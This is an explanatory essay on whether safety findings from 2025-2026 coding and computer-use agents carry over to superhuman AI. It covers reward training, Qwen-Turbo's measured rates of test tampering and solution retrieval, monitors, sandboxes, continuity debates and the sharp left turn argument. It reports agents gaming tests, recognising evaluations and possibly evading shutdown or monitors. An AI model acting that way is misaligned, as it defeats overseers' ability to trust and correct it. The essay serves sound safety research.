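# Do Safety Lessons from Today's AI Agents Carry Over to Superhuman Ones? The Dispute over Continuity

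## Present agents, superhuman agents and what it means for a finding to transfer

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps. It writes and runs code, searches the web or operates a computer's screen, with a person checking only occasionally. Safety researchers study how often these agents cheat on tasks, deceive their users or exceed their instructions, and which changes in training or supervision reduce such failures. This research is useful now because companies already use the agents. Many safety researchers, however, worry most about future AI far more capable than any human expert, and they hope that lessons from the agents of 2025 and 2026 will help keep those later systems safe. Whether the lessons carry over depends largely on continuity, meaning how smooth the transition is from today's agents to superhuman ones.

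"Present agents" are the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 that carry out long tasks by writing code, using tools or operating a computer. A superhuman agent would be better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, so people could not reliably check or stop it unaided. This is a higher bar than the usual one for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI. It might take weeks or decades, and it can be even, with capability climbing steadily, or uneven, with capability climbing in jumps.

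### How developers train an agent

Every present agent is built around a general-purpose AI model, which developers train in stages. In pre-training, they feed a neural network huge amounts of text, and often images and audio. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections. Bengio and colleagues say this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but hasn't yet been trained to carry out tasks.

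Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers may train it further on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and the training process rewards the desirable ones and penalises the rest. The reward can come from human judgements. For coding agents it often comes from a program that checks the result, which researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This variant suits any domain where a machine can check correctness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games.

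One round of such training is simple to describe. As *ReSyn* (2026) sets it out, the developer's software draws a question and the model generates several candidate solutions. A verifier, V, gives each solution a reward of 1 if it judges the solution correct and 0 if it does not. An update to the model's parameters then makes the rewarded solutions likelier and the unrewarded ones less likely. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide* the training goal amounts to maximising

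E[verify(y, y*)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where y is the model's solution and y* the reference answer. The first term is the average score that the verifier gives. The second measures how far the model in training, π_θ, has drifted from a reference model, π_ref, and the number β sets the price of drifting. Nothing in the formula refers to what the developer wanted, except through the verifier.

For software tasks, someone has to supply the verifier. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen developers produce tasks in bulk. Their software takes a change that programmers made to fix a reported fault in a public project, separates the repair from its accompanying tests, and restores the project to its broken state. A task qualifies only if the tests fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. The agent receives the broken project and a description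 of the fault, and the reward is a plain pass or fail. Other developers generate the tests as well. *CodeMidas* (2026) trains coding agents on synthesised tests alone, with no learned model to judge the quality of the code.

An agent takes many actions in one attempt at a task, and the reward usually comes for the attempt as a whole. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, reports that developers used this multi-turn, end-to-end reinforcement learning to train research and coding agents in 2025 and 2026. It also finds that the difficulty of checking what an agent did often limits progress more than raw capability does. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning for its *Computer-Using Agent* in early 2025. It combined the resulting reasoning with a model's ability to interpret images, and trained the agent to use the buttons, menus and text fields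 that people see on a screen.

### How an agent acts

The model only produces output, mostly text. A program around it, which engineers call the harness or scaffolding, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks for a diagram in a project's README file. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model generates some reasoning and then a tool call, here a command to print the file. The harness runs the command, appends the file's text to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model produces a message to the user instead of another tool call. The message may say only that the diagram is in place, since the real product is the edited file.

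A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and each one makes the prompt longer. Models can only process a limited amount of text at once, so when the prompt gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues working.

A computer-use agent runs through the same cycle using screenshots. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use*, the model receives a screenshot and returns actions such as clicks, scrolling or typing. The harness carries them out and sends back a new screenshot.

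Most present agents generate a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps written out in words, before they give an answer or call a tool. Training a model to work through problems this way improves its results on hard tasks, and researchers can read the steps. Bengio and colleagues say that a chain of thought can indicate how a model arrived at its answer, which is a weaker claim than saying that it records the process.

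### Alignment and two ways of missing it

Bengio and colleagues define alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and misalignment as the propensity to use them in ways that conflict with these. Depending on the context, the intentions that count may be those of a developer, a user or society at large. Alignment differs from competence. An agent that tries to repair a fault and fails lacks skill, whereas an agent that could repair the fault but instead edits the test so that it passes is misaligned.

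That second agent is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The Qwen Team treats reward hacking as a special case of a false positive, where the tests accept something that does not solve the problem. Many false positives involve no exploit. *CodeMidas* cites research that found that a widely used set of coding tests had accepted some incorrect repairs because the tests checked too little. In reward hacking, the agent exploits a gap, for instance by fetching the original programmers' solution from the internet. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* says that verifiable rewards have the advantage of leaving no flawed reward model to exploit, and that the only remaining failure is a solution that passes the check without being correct. In coding, that failure is a large enough problem to take up much of the Qwen Team's paper.

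Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish test settings from real use more often than they did a year earlier, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Evaluation awareness complicates nearly every measurement of an agent's conduct, because the agent may have recognised the test and behaved differently as a result.

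### Four kinds of finding

Research on present agents produces results of different sorts, and they need not stand or fall together.

The most familiar kind of finding is a behaviour and its rate. The Qwen Team ran an automated review of the training runs of one of its models, Qwen-Turbo, to find behaviour that could earn a pass without honest debugging. The agent retrieved material containing the solution in 4.32% of runs, tampered with the machinery that runs the tests in 8.25%, and searched the project's history in 21.11%. Not every such run was a successful hack, and the developers had already removed later changes from the project histories and cut off network access where a task did not need it. These rates describe a model in a particular set-up. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites a study of tool-using agents in which minor changes to the harness reversed the order of a leaderboard.

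A finding may also identify what in training causes a behaviour. The tests in these coding tasks check only the final state of the project, so a repair and a copied solution earn the same reward. Runs in which Qwen-Turbo retrieved the solution passed 72.34% of the time, against 59.99% for all runs, so such a reward favours retrieval. Runs with tampering passed only 41.47% of the time, which suggests that the same reward discourages tampering, at least in this environment. This evidence is thin, because the correlation between retrieval and success is just 0.054 and tasks with easily found solutions may also be easier to solve. To establish the cause firmly, researchers would have to train models under different rewards and compare them. Outsiders can rarely do so because, as *Autonomous Research Agents* points out, a released agent typically comes without a reward specification that others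 could run.

A finding can also concern the effect of a fix. The Qwen Team added a judge that screens out badly specified tasks and a monitor that follows the agent's actions through each run. Across three variants of SWE-Bench, a benchmark built from real software faults, the agent's rate of resolving tasks by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while its rate of clean solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The rise in clean solutions matters as much as the fall in hacking, because developers would have little interest in a fix that stopped the cheating by making the agent useless.

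Finally, some findings are lessons about containment (where to put barriers around an agent) or organisation (who has to approve what). A sandbox is a barrier that restricts what an AI system can directly affect. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides, and that tools a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. An engineer doesn't need to know anything about the model's goals to learn from this that a barrier around one tool does not contain the whole agent. OpenAI also advises developers to run computer-use agents in an isolated browser or virtual machine, to block every site and action that is not on an approved list, and to ask for a person's approval just before a risky step. This is engineering advice and has no measured success rate.

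### What it means for a finding to transfer

A finding transfers if it remains true, or remains a good guide to action, for a much more capable system. A broader statement that a measurement supports might carry over even if the exact number does not. Nobody expects a superhuman agent to retrieve solutions in 4.32% of its runs, but it might still be true that agents rewarded for passing tests will sometimes take a shortcut when one is available. A single measurement on one model gives weaker support to broader statements, so a claim of transfer has to specify which statement is supposed to carry over.

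A finding can still be "a good guide to action" after its details go out of date. The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward function stays effective as a model becomes more capable, and that developers must keep rebuilding their checks. If so, the monitor that cut hacking to 0.56% will eventually stop being effective, but the practice of building a new monitor for each stronger model might remain useful.

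A result can stay true after the method that produced it has stopped working. The automated review of Qwen-Turbo's runs worked because the reviewer could recognise shortcuts in the record. If a far more capable agent had the same tendency to take shortcuts but found ones that no reviewer could recognise, the measured rate would be close to zero. Conversely, the same tests could still work on stronger models and show that the behaviour had gone. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay, argues that current alignment methods rely on human supervision and that people will not be able to supervise superhuman models reliably. That may well be right, but it does not settle whether what researchers learned under supervision was true. For a fix, whether the method still works and whether the result still holds are nearly the same question, because a monitor that cannot recognise a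 hack cannot prevent it.

Whether a finding transfers also depends on how much more capable the later system is. A commenter on *PSA*, a June 2026 forum post about how few people work directly on aligning superintelligent AI, distinguishes techniques meant to work at any level of capability from techniques meant for the earliest superintelligent systems. The second kind might be much easier to find, and could be enough if those early systems had enough time to work out how to align their successors. A finding could therefore transfer to the first superhuman agents but not to later ones.

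### The dispute

Researchers disagree about how much of the work on present agents will transfer in any of these senses. John Wentworth's essay *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) compares the field to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Wentworth argues that researchers who choose easy problems have results to show and so keep their funding, while those who try the hard ones get nowhere and leave, until most of the field is studying what is tractable and little of its work bears on human survival. Some who share his pessimism also expect what Nate Soares calls a sharp left turn, in which an AI's capabilities come to generalise widely but its alignment does not. Others hold that present agents are the best evidence available. One reply to *PSA* argues that many techniques and lessons from existing systems will probably remain important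 for more powerful ones, including methods of supervision, the study of how training generalises and research into models' internal workings. Its writer also sees a real chance that such methods will break down if AI progress accelerates sharply. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that progress on current models led David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to lower his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research. The same article warns that some of the biggest problems remain far from solved and that many more are still to come.

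## Four things that may or may not be continuous

People who call the path from present agents to superhuman ones continuous can mean at least four things.

- Continuity in inputs means that capability rises without large jumps as compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training), data and research effort rise.
- Continuity in time means that capability rises without large jumps from month to month.
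- Continuity of kind means that the stronger system has the same sort of cognition, training and goals as the weaker one.
- Continuity of stakes means that the worst result of a failure grows gradually and does not pass abruptly from recoverable to irreversible.

Any of these can hold while another fails, so evidence for one need not be evidence for the rest.

### Where the four come apart

Progress that is smooth in research effort can still be abrupt by the calendar if AI systems supply the effort. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's long account of its safety strategy, use a model from growth economics to describe how this could happen:

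(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, I is the research effort going into it and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. While people do the research, I grows slowly. If AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, c, then effort grows in proportion to their own efficiency, so I = cA and the equation becomes

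dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − β + 1)

When λ exceeds β, growth in this model is faster than exponential. A given amount of effort still produces what the original formula predicts, but effort grows so fast that capability jumps within a short period. Shah and colleagues cite estimates by Erdil and others that put λ/β at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. In other fields the median estimate was above 1, though not by a statistically significant margin. The model leaves out the experiments that AI research needs, which biases its growth estimates upward, and holds the number of chips fixed, which biases them downward.

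A large one-off purchase of compute can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by Todd, looks at Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026. Mythos represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Outside estimates on Epoch's own scale put the model roughly on trend, although a reader pointed out that these estimates only convert Anthropic's figures. Todd considers chance and an unusually large increase in training compute the most likely explanations, and notes that Mythos costs about five times as much to use. If compute is the explanation, capabilities jumped relative to time but not relative to inputs, and Mythos is quite possibly the same kind of system as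 its predecessor.

Smooth progress can also hide a change in how a model works. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a public family of small language models with saved copies from throughout training. Language models' average error in predicting text falls smoothly as the models grow, but the ability to continue a repeated sequence of numbers appeared suddenly, between one saved copy and the next. It appeared at different points in training runs that began from different random values, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. The jump coincided with a change in the attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on. Some heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to pick out the item to copy. Transplanting the new attention patterns into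 the copy saved just before the jump recovered most of the ability. The experiment therefore shows that kind can change abruptly while inputs change smoothly. It is weak evidence about how far this will happen in a frontier model, because the largest of these models had only 410 million parameters and learning to copy a sequence is a far smaller change than acquiring a new goal.

Stakes can jump while the model stays the same. Suppose a company runs a coding agent in a sandbox, where its worst mistake would ruin a test project, and then puts the same agent in charge of the servers that run and monitor it. The agent's capability and goals haven't changed, but it could now do much more damage. A small gain in capability could also raise the stakes sharply if it lets the agent switch off its monitor. Conversely, stakes can stay low even for a radically new kind of system if the developer tests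 it in isolation, on tasks where people can undo any damage.

### What Google DeepMind assumes

The best-known safety plan to rely openly on continuity assumes it for only one of the four. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will scale fairly smoothly and predictably with compute, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. They assume nothing about how fast progress will be in calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research and capabilities leap within a few months, the assumption still holds as long as research effort has leapt too.

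Two parts of the DeepMind plan depend on this assumption. First, researchers can test their safety methods on each system in turn and discover mistaken beliefs as capabilities improve. Second, they can prepare for what the next few increases in scale might plausibly bring, without needing methods that would hold against an arbitrarily powerful AI. For example, they could strengthen sandboxes before models become able to copy their own weights out of the company. The plan still requires foresight, but the assumption makes extrapolating trends an acceptable way to get it.

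The plan can still work despite sudden improvements if they do not take a model from complete failure to reliable success in one step, are rare enough for developers to deal with each one, and affect narrow abilities. Shah and colleagues argue that a narrow jump is less dangerous because the model's other weaknesses will still prevent it from completing most real tasks.

They support the assumption with the record of earlier technologies and of AI. They cite Owen's finding that scores on broad collections of tests are predictable to within 20 percentage points when compute rises tenfold, and a result by Gadre and colleagues with an error of about one point. On individual tasks, they found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% accuracy in one step. In both of the cases they name, GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a puzzle about hindsight, developers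 had increased training compute roughly tenfold or more.

Shah and colleagues take most seriously the objection that many abilities might appear at the same time once a model's reasoning passes some threshold of coherence. Chain-of-thought prompting is a precedent, since it helps only models above a certain size. Shah and colleagues reply that performance with this technique, averaged over many tasks, still improves smoothly with scale, and that other technologies have thresholds too but seldom progress in jumps.

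This is a reasonable case for continuity in inputs over the next few generations, but an error of up to 20 points could still mean unpleasant surprises on a dangerous task. The assumption also covers less than a sceptic about transfer would want, because the plan concerns systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks and leaves the new risks of superintelligence to future work. The researchers say that a change of paradigm would force them to rethink the approach. Because the assumption is about capability, it would still hold if a model's capabilities rose smoothly while its goals changed.

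If automated research compresses several generations of AI into a few months, people will also have little time to study each one. Shah and colleagues expect AI to do much of the safety work by then, so progress would look closer to trend when measured against the amount of thought spent preparing for it. That helps only if AI speeds up safety research about as much as capabilities research, and if people can trust the systems doing the safety research.

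### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In its example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it exceeds ten years and large if it exceeds a hundred. It calls a discontinuity robust if it judges the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure.

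The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends contained at least one substantial discontinuity, and 15 contained a large one. The group counted 88 substantial discontinuities from 63 events, but only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust. Grace (2020) adds that another five produced robust discontinuities of ten to a hundred years. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat these frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

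Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years' progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump of 2,085 years' progress in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean. Any jumps in the two AI cases were much smaller. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was not a jump of more than ten years either, although AI Impacts had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with.

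The kind of trend in which jumps occurred may matter more than the number of jumps. Large discontinuities appeared in 11 of 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the height of buildings or the size of ships, but in none of the six that came closer to measuring what a product was for, such as cotton ginned per person per day. Nuclear weapons were an abrupt advance in explosive power per unit of weight, but not clearly an advance in explosive power per dollar. Six trends are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits DeepMind's expectation that after a breakthrough on one part of a problem, other parts still limit overall progress.

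The measure has two weaknesses here. First, its results depend on how researchers extend the old trend. The tonnage of Royal Navy ships shows eleven substantial discontinuities against a linear or exponential trend but none against a hyperbolic one, which curves upwards faster. Second, it measures jumps relative to time, while Shah and colleagues use the survey as a base rate for jumps relative to inputs. A jump over time may just reflect a burst of spending, so the survey probably overstates how often jumps relative to inputs occur, which would strengthen their argument. The survey is less reassuring about continuity in time. It counts only jumps of at least ten years' progress, but AI developers now release major models every few months, and a jump of a single year could leave safety researchers badly unprepared.

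### The dispute over emergent abilities

In AI, the argument about jumps began with language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed dozens of abilities that large models had and smaller ones lacked. It called them emergent and said that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² calculations.

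One of their cases shows that a model's failure on a test may not carry over to models trained with more compute. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the test with a similar design and about eight times the compute.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation. Suppose that a model gets each token (a word fragment or digit) right with probability p, and that p rises smoothly as the model grows. If the answer is L tokens long and the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, then

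accuracy ≈ p^L

With five digits, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts accuracy from 3% to 59%. If the researcher instead scores the same answers by counting wrong digits, the average falls steadily from 2.5 to 0.5.

When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting errors, the sudden improvement became gradual. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection but thought it an incomplete explanation, because abilities also emerged on tasks where the model only had to choose an answer. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice grading also has a threshold. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which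 gives credit for the probability a model assigns to the right option, the jumps disappeared.

A later paper, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compares models by their error in predicting text instead of by size. On two large multiple-choice tests, performance began to improve only once that error fell below a certain level, and this threshold remained when performance was measured with the Brier score.

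Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of different random starting points to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many sizes the models split into two groups, which neither side had expected. One group had learned to add longer numbers and the other had not, and the split persisted under a continuous measure of error. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result flipped from failure to success. The paper also reports a similar split on a standard multiple-choice test among 80 retrained copies of a small Qwen model, though much of that split came from whether a copy had learned to answer in the right format.

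A developer usually trains one frontier model at a given scale. No one could afford to check Zhao and colleagues' result at that scale in the same way, but if it holds there, continuity in inputs might be true of the average over many possible training runs and false of the one model the developer releases.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability that jumps on a pass-or-fail measure but improves smoothly on a finer one should count as emergent. For safety, the answer depends on which measure tracks the harm. An agent that gets most of the steps of a cyberattack right still fails to break in. If an attack requires 100 independent steps to all succeed, raising the agent's reliability on each from 95% to 99% raises its chance of success from 0.6% to 37%. Shah and colleagues concede, against their own position, that people often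 care about the abrupt measure and may identify the smooth one only after the ability has appeared. The mirage argument therefore supports continuity in inputs better than it supports the hope that dangerous abilities will arrive with plenty of warning.

### Two series from 2025 and 2026

Current data show both a trend and a jump above it. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the ECI record rose from 150 with OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. At that rate the record would have risen by about 15 points in those 13 months, but it rose by 17. By AI Impacts' method, the discontinuity is about seven weeks of progress at the trend rate.

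The ECI record has since risen to 174, according to Globaia, which charts Epoch's data. Globaia's series starts at 122 for GPT-4, but an earlier Epoch table gave that model 125.8, so scores from the two editions are not exactly comparable. Still, a rise of several points within months would fit METR's November 2026 finding of faster progress.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was uneven. This benchmark puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September on the standard harness, which the foundation uses for like-for-like comparison. Scores therefore rose 30 points in about four months, then another 32 in six weeks. At the earlier pace, a score as high as Astra's would have come about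 three months later, but two data points are too few to establish a trend.

Together, the two series look like the sort of surprise that DeepMind's plan can tolerate, in which one test shows a jump while the broad average stays close to its trend line. They do not test DeepMind's assumption directly, because both plot capability against time. A direct test would require knowing how much compute, data and research effort went into each model.

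They are even weaker evidence about continuity of kind. The ECI combines so many tests that its total can rise steadily while the source of the gains changes from, say, wider knowledge to better planning. The source has already changed once. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which developers train to use a long chain of thought. Epoch AI finds that the record score has since risen by 14 points a year, against 6 for models without this training. The new training method affected much of what later models do, but it appears in the index only as a faster rise. The index also doesn't measure goals, so two models with the same score could behave quite differently when the reward and the user's wishes conflict.

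The jump on ARC-AGI-3 has several possible explanations. A new kind of cognition might seem more plausible here, since models went from almost never doing something that people do easily to doing it fairly reliably in under six months. But a developer might also have trained a model on similar puzzles, or small gains in reliability at each step of a long task might have multiplied into a large one, the effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described. The score also depends on the harness. On the day Astra scored 62.7%, it scored 99.9% on another of the foundation's harnesses, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in context. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes only the higher figure. The 37-point difference came from the software around the model and was larger than the gap between Astra and Claude Opus 5.

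Researchers could get better evidence about continuity of kind by looking inside successive models, as Baherwani and colleagues did with small ones, and by comparing the causes of the models' failures. If two generations of agents both tamper with tests because their training rewarded passing by any means, they have something important in common, even if their scores are far apart.

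## The sharp left turn argument, premise by premise

The sharp left turn is a prediction that continuity of kind will fail. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), expects some team eventually to build an AI that generalises far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and so to threaten the whole world more or less single-handedly. As its capabilities leap forward, its alignment will turn out to have been shallow. Soares says openly that he is summarising his view instead of arguing for it, so any numbered version has to fill some gaps. The argument runs roughly like this:

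1. An AI that becomes good enough at general problem-solving becomes capable in many domains at once, including some that it never trained on.
2. That gain comes fast, compared with the time people need to study the system and correct it.
3. Nothing of comparable strength pulls the AI's goals towards what its developers want.
4. So the safety properties that developers observed before the gain break when it comes.

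Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds in *AGI Ruin*, an essay from the same year, that many safeguards may fail at about the same time. Different safeguards depend on different facts about the weaker system, and a fast gain in capability may make many of those facts false. Developers who could have repaired one failure would then face many at once.

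### Why alignment would stay behind

Soares supports the first two premises with human history. People reached the Moon without many generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. Animal performance on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity rose abruptly after humans arrived. His argument does not rely on an AI rewriting its own code, since people outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

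The third premise matters most. Soares compares good thinking to a well that a system can slide into from many directions. Very different training tasks teach the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making useful plans, because those lessons share a simple logical structure. But a system can apply these lessons to any goal, and Soares sees no similar pull towards the goals its developers want. Yudkowsky explains the difference by which errors training can detect. An AI with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training corrects it. If an AI's goal matches the reward in every case that training covers but differs from it elsewhere, training has no error to detect.

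*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* describes the same asymmetry in terms of neural networks. Training favours simple solutions, which helps a model that acts intelligently in training to keep doing so outside it. The essay argues that this preference does much less to keep a model acting in line with human values. The main obstacle, in its account, is that an AI could understand perfectly well what its supervisors want and still pursue something else.

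The fourth step can happen in two ways, which Soares doesn't distinguish. An AI's goals might stay the same while its new abilities give it options where those goals no longer lead to good conduct. Or the gain in ability might damage alignment directly. For example, an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, and a more capable agent is better at noticing that reason and at working around a trained habit of accepting shutdown. The difference matters for research because in the first case researchers could, at least in principle, have found the fault in the weaker system, whereas in the second it may not have been there yet.

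### What follows for a study of a coding agent

Soares illustrates his view with a fictional company, OpenMind. It trains AIs in games and simulations to follow instructions in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. The company decides that alignment is easy, but then one of its systems takes the sharp left turn. The training to accept shutdown fails, while the training that stopped the AI from convincing itself that bad situations were unlikely still works, because it made the AI more accurate.

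The same distinction would apply to fixes to a coding agent. Suppose developers train an agent to stop misreading error messages and to stop editing tests. On Soares's account, the first lesson should survive, since nearly every later task reinforces it. The second might not, because a far more capable agent will find more occasions when tampering would help it and go unnoticed. A monitor like the Qwen Team's could still succeed with the original agent, but a low hacking rate would be very weak evidence of how the agent's successors would behave after a sharp left turn.

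If the argument is right, then, reassuring findings, which show that a failure is absent or that a fix works, lose most of their value. Soares expects systems to improve on various measures of alignment before the turn, giving developers a false sense of security. Warning findings, which show that a failure occurs, keep more of their value. If rewarding an agent for passing tests has once produced an agent that cheats, we still know that such rewards can produce cheating. *takes on takeoff* lists two further problems with a discontinuity: a warning might come too late to act on, and schemes in which one AI supervises a slightly more capable one would stop working if the gap between the two became large.

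This makes the argument hard to test. If good results from present agents do not count against it, a sceptic can fairly ask what evidence would. Soares admits that most of the early evidence he expected has already arrived, so people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late, which he calls inconvenient. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might AI passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he cannot specify those thresholds in advance. The argument could still be true, but for now its credibility depends on its premises, and much of their support comes from a single case.

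### The analogy with human evolution

That case is the origin of our species. Natural selection favoured apes with high inclusive genetic fitness, meaning success in passing on their genes, directly or through relatives. The apes evolved hunger and sexual desire, which served fitness well enough in their surroundings. Humans became able to understand fitness as a goal, which apes could not, but they did not adopt it and invented contraception instead. In the analogy, natural selection corresponds to the training process, humans to the trained AI, and fitness to whatever the developers reward.

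In a long reply published in 2023, AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that the human jump happened for reasons specific to evolution. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies, and only small genetic changes pass to the next generation. Human culture removed this bottleneck. In Pope's rough calculation, if a brain makes two learning updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches their children, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

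AI developers do not waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computation into training one large model, rather than running billions of steps of learning inside each of a long series of models, deleting the results and making one small adjustment to the design each time. Pope concludes that AI has no comparable store of wasted learning that a new system could start to use. He also denies that contraception is a case of an AI-like system behaving well in training and badly afterwards. People learn throughout their lives, so an ancient human and a modern one are the products of two different training runs.

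Pope's explanation removes most of the support that evolution gave to the second premise, but it does not show that the premise is false. Pope himself thinks takeoff could be fast, either because AIs take over AI research or because they start to gather and refine their own training data. He expects alignment methods to keep working through these changes. In support, he lists eight methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better scaling rules and more efficient ways to spread training across chips. He expects no combination of a method and an advance to fail catastrophically, though he makes an exception for methods that depend on the details of a model's internal structure. He considers AIs refining their own data the riskier route to fast takeoff, because the feedback could carry them away from human values.

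Pope's proposal to test these pairings by experiment is a good one, but his list is only a prediction. Most of the advances he lists are also modest. A better optimiser changes a model much less than a new way of learning would, and people who expect a sharp left turn are worried about the larger changes.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor match for AI training. In a 2025 review of the dispute, he instead imagines a designer called Ev who creates the human brain 100,000 years ago. She gives people innate drives that lead to behaviour that helps them survive and reproduce in the Africa of that time, tests them there and then leaves. When she returns today, people have roughly the same brains, but they also have nuclear weapons, video games and hormonal birth control. Nobody upgraded them or gave them new training data. They worked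 everything out themselves, and in doing so entered situations that Ev had never tested.

This version answers Pope's objection better than the original, because Ev corresponds to a programmer and a human lifetime of learning corresponds to training. It also avoids a dispute about whether evolution failed. Some critics point out that people still have children and have not died out. Others reply that birth rates in most countries are below replacement, and that men do not spend their savings on the chance to donate sperm. Byrnes needs only the weaker claim that someone who knew the drives in full detail would still have been surprised by the results.

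Even so, Ev had no way of checking on her creations, whereas AI developers can watch, test and retrain theirs. A commenter on Soares's post observes that AI will resemble human evolution in some ways and not in others, and that any solution to alignment will use at least one of the differences. The human example shows that a learner can outgrow the goals its drives were meant to serve, but it doesn't show which of those differences would prevent that.

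### Whether alignment generalises further than capability

The researcher Beren Millidge reverses Soares's third premise, arguing that alignment probably generalises further than capabilities do. He reasons that people usually find it easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about. For example, someone can firmly oppose making a dangerous virus without knowing how to make one. If developers can give an AI human preferences, those preferences already cover many things that neither people nor the AI yet know how to do.

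Millidge's point is a good reason to expect an AI to know what people would think of a new plan, but a weaker reason to expect it to care. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* describes this gap. Experiments on current models provide only indirect evidence about whether the AI will care.

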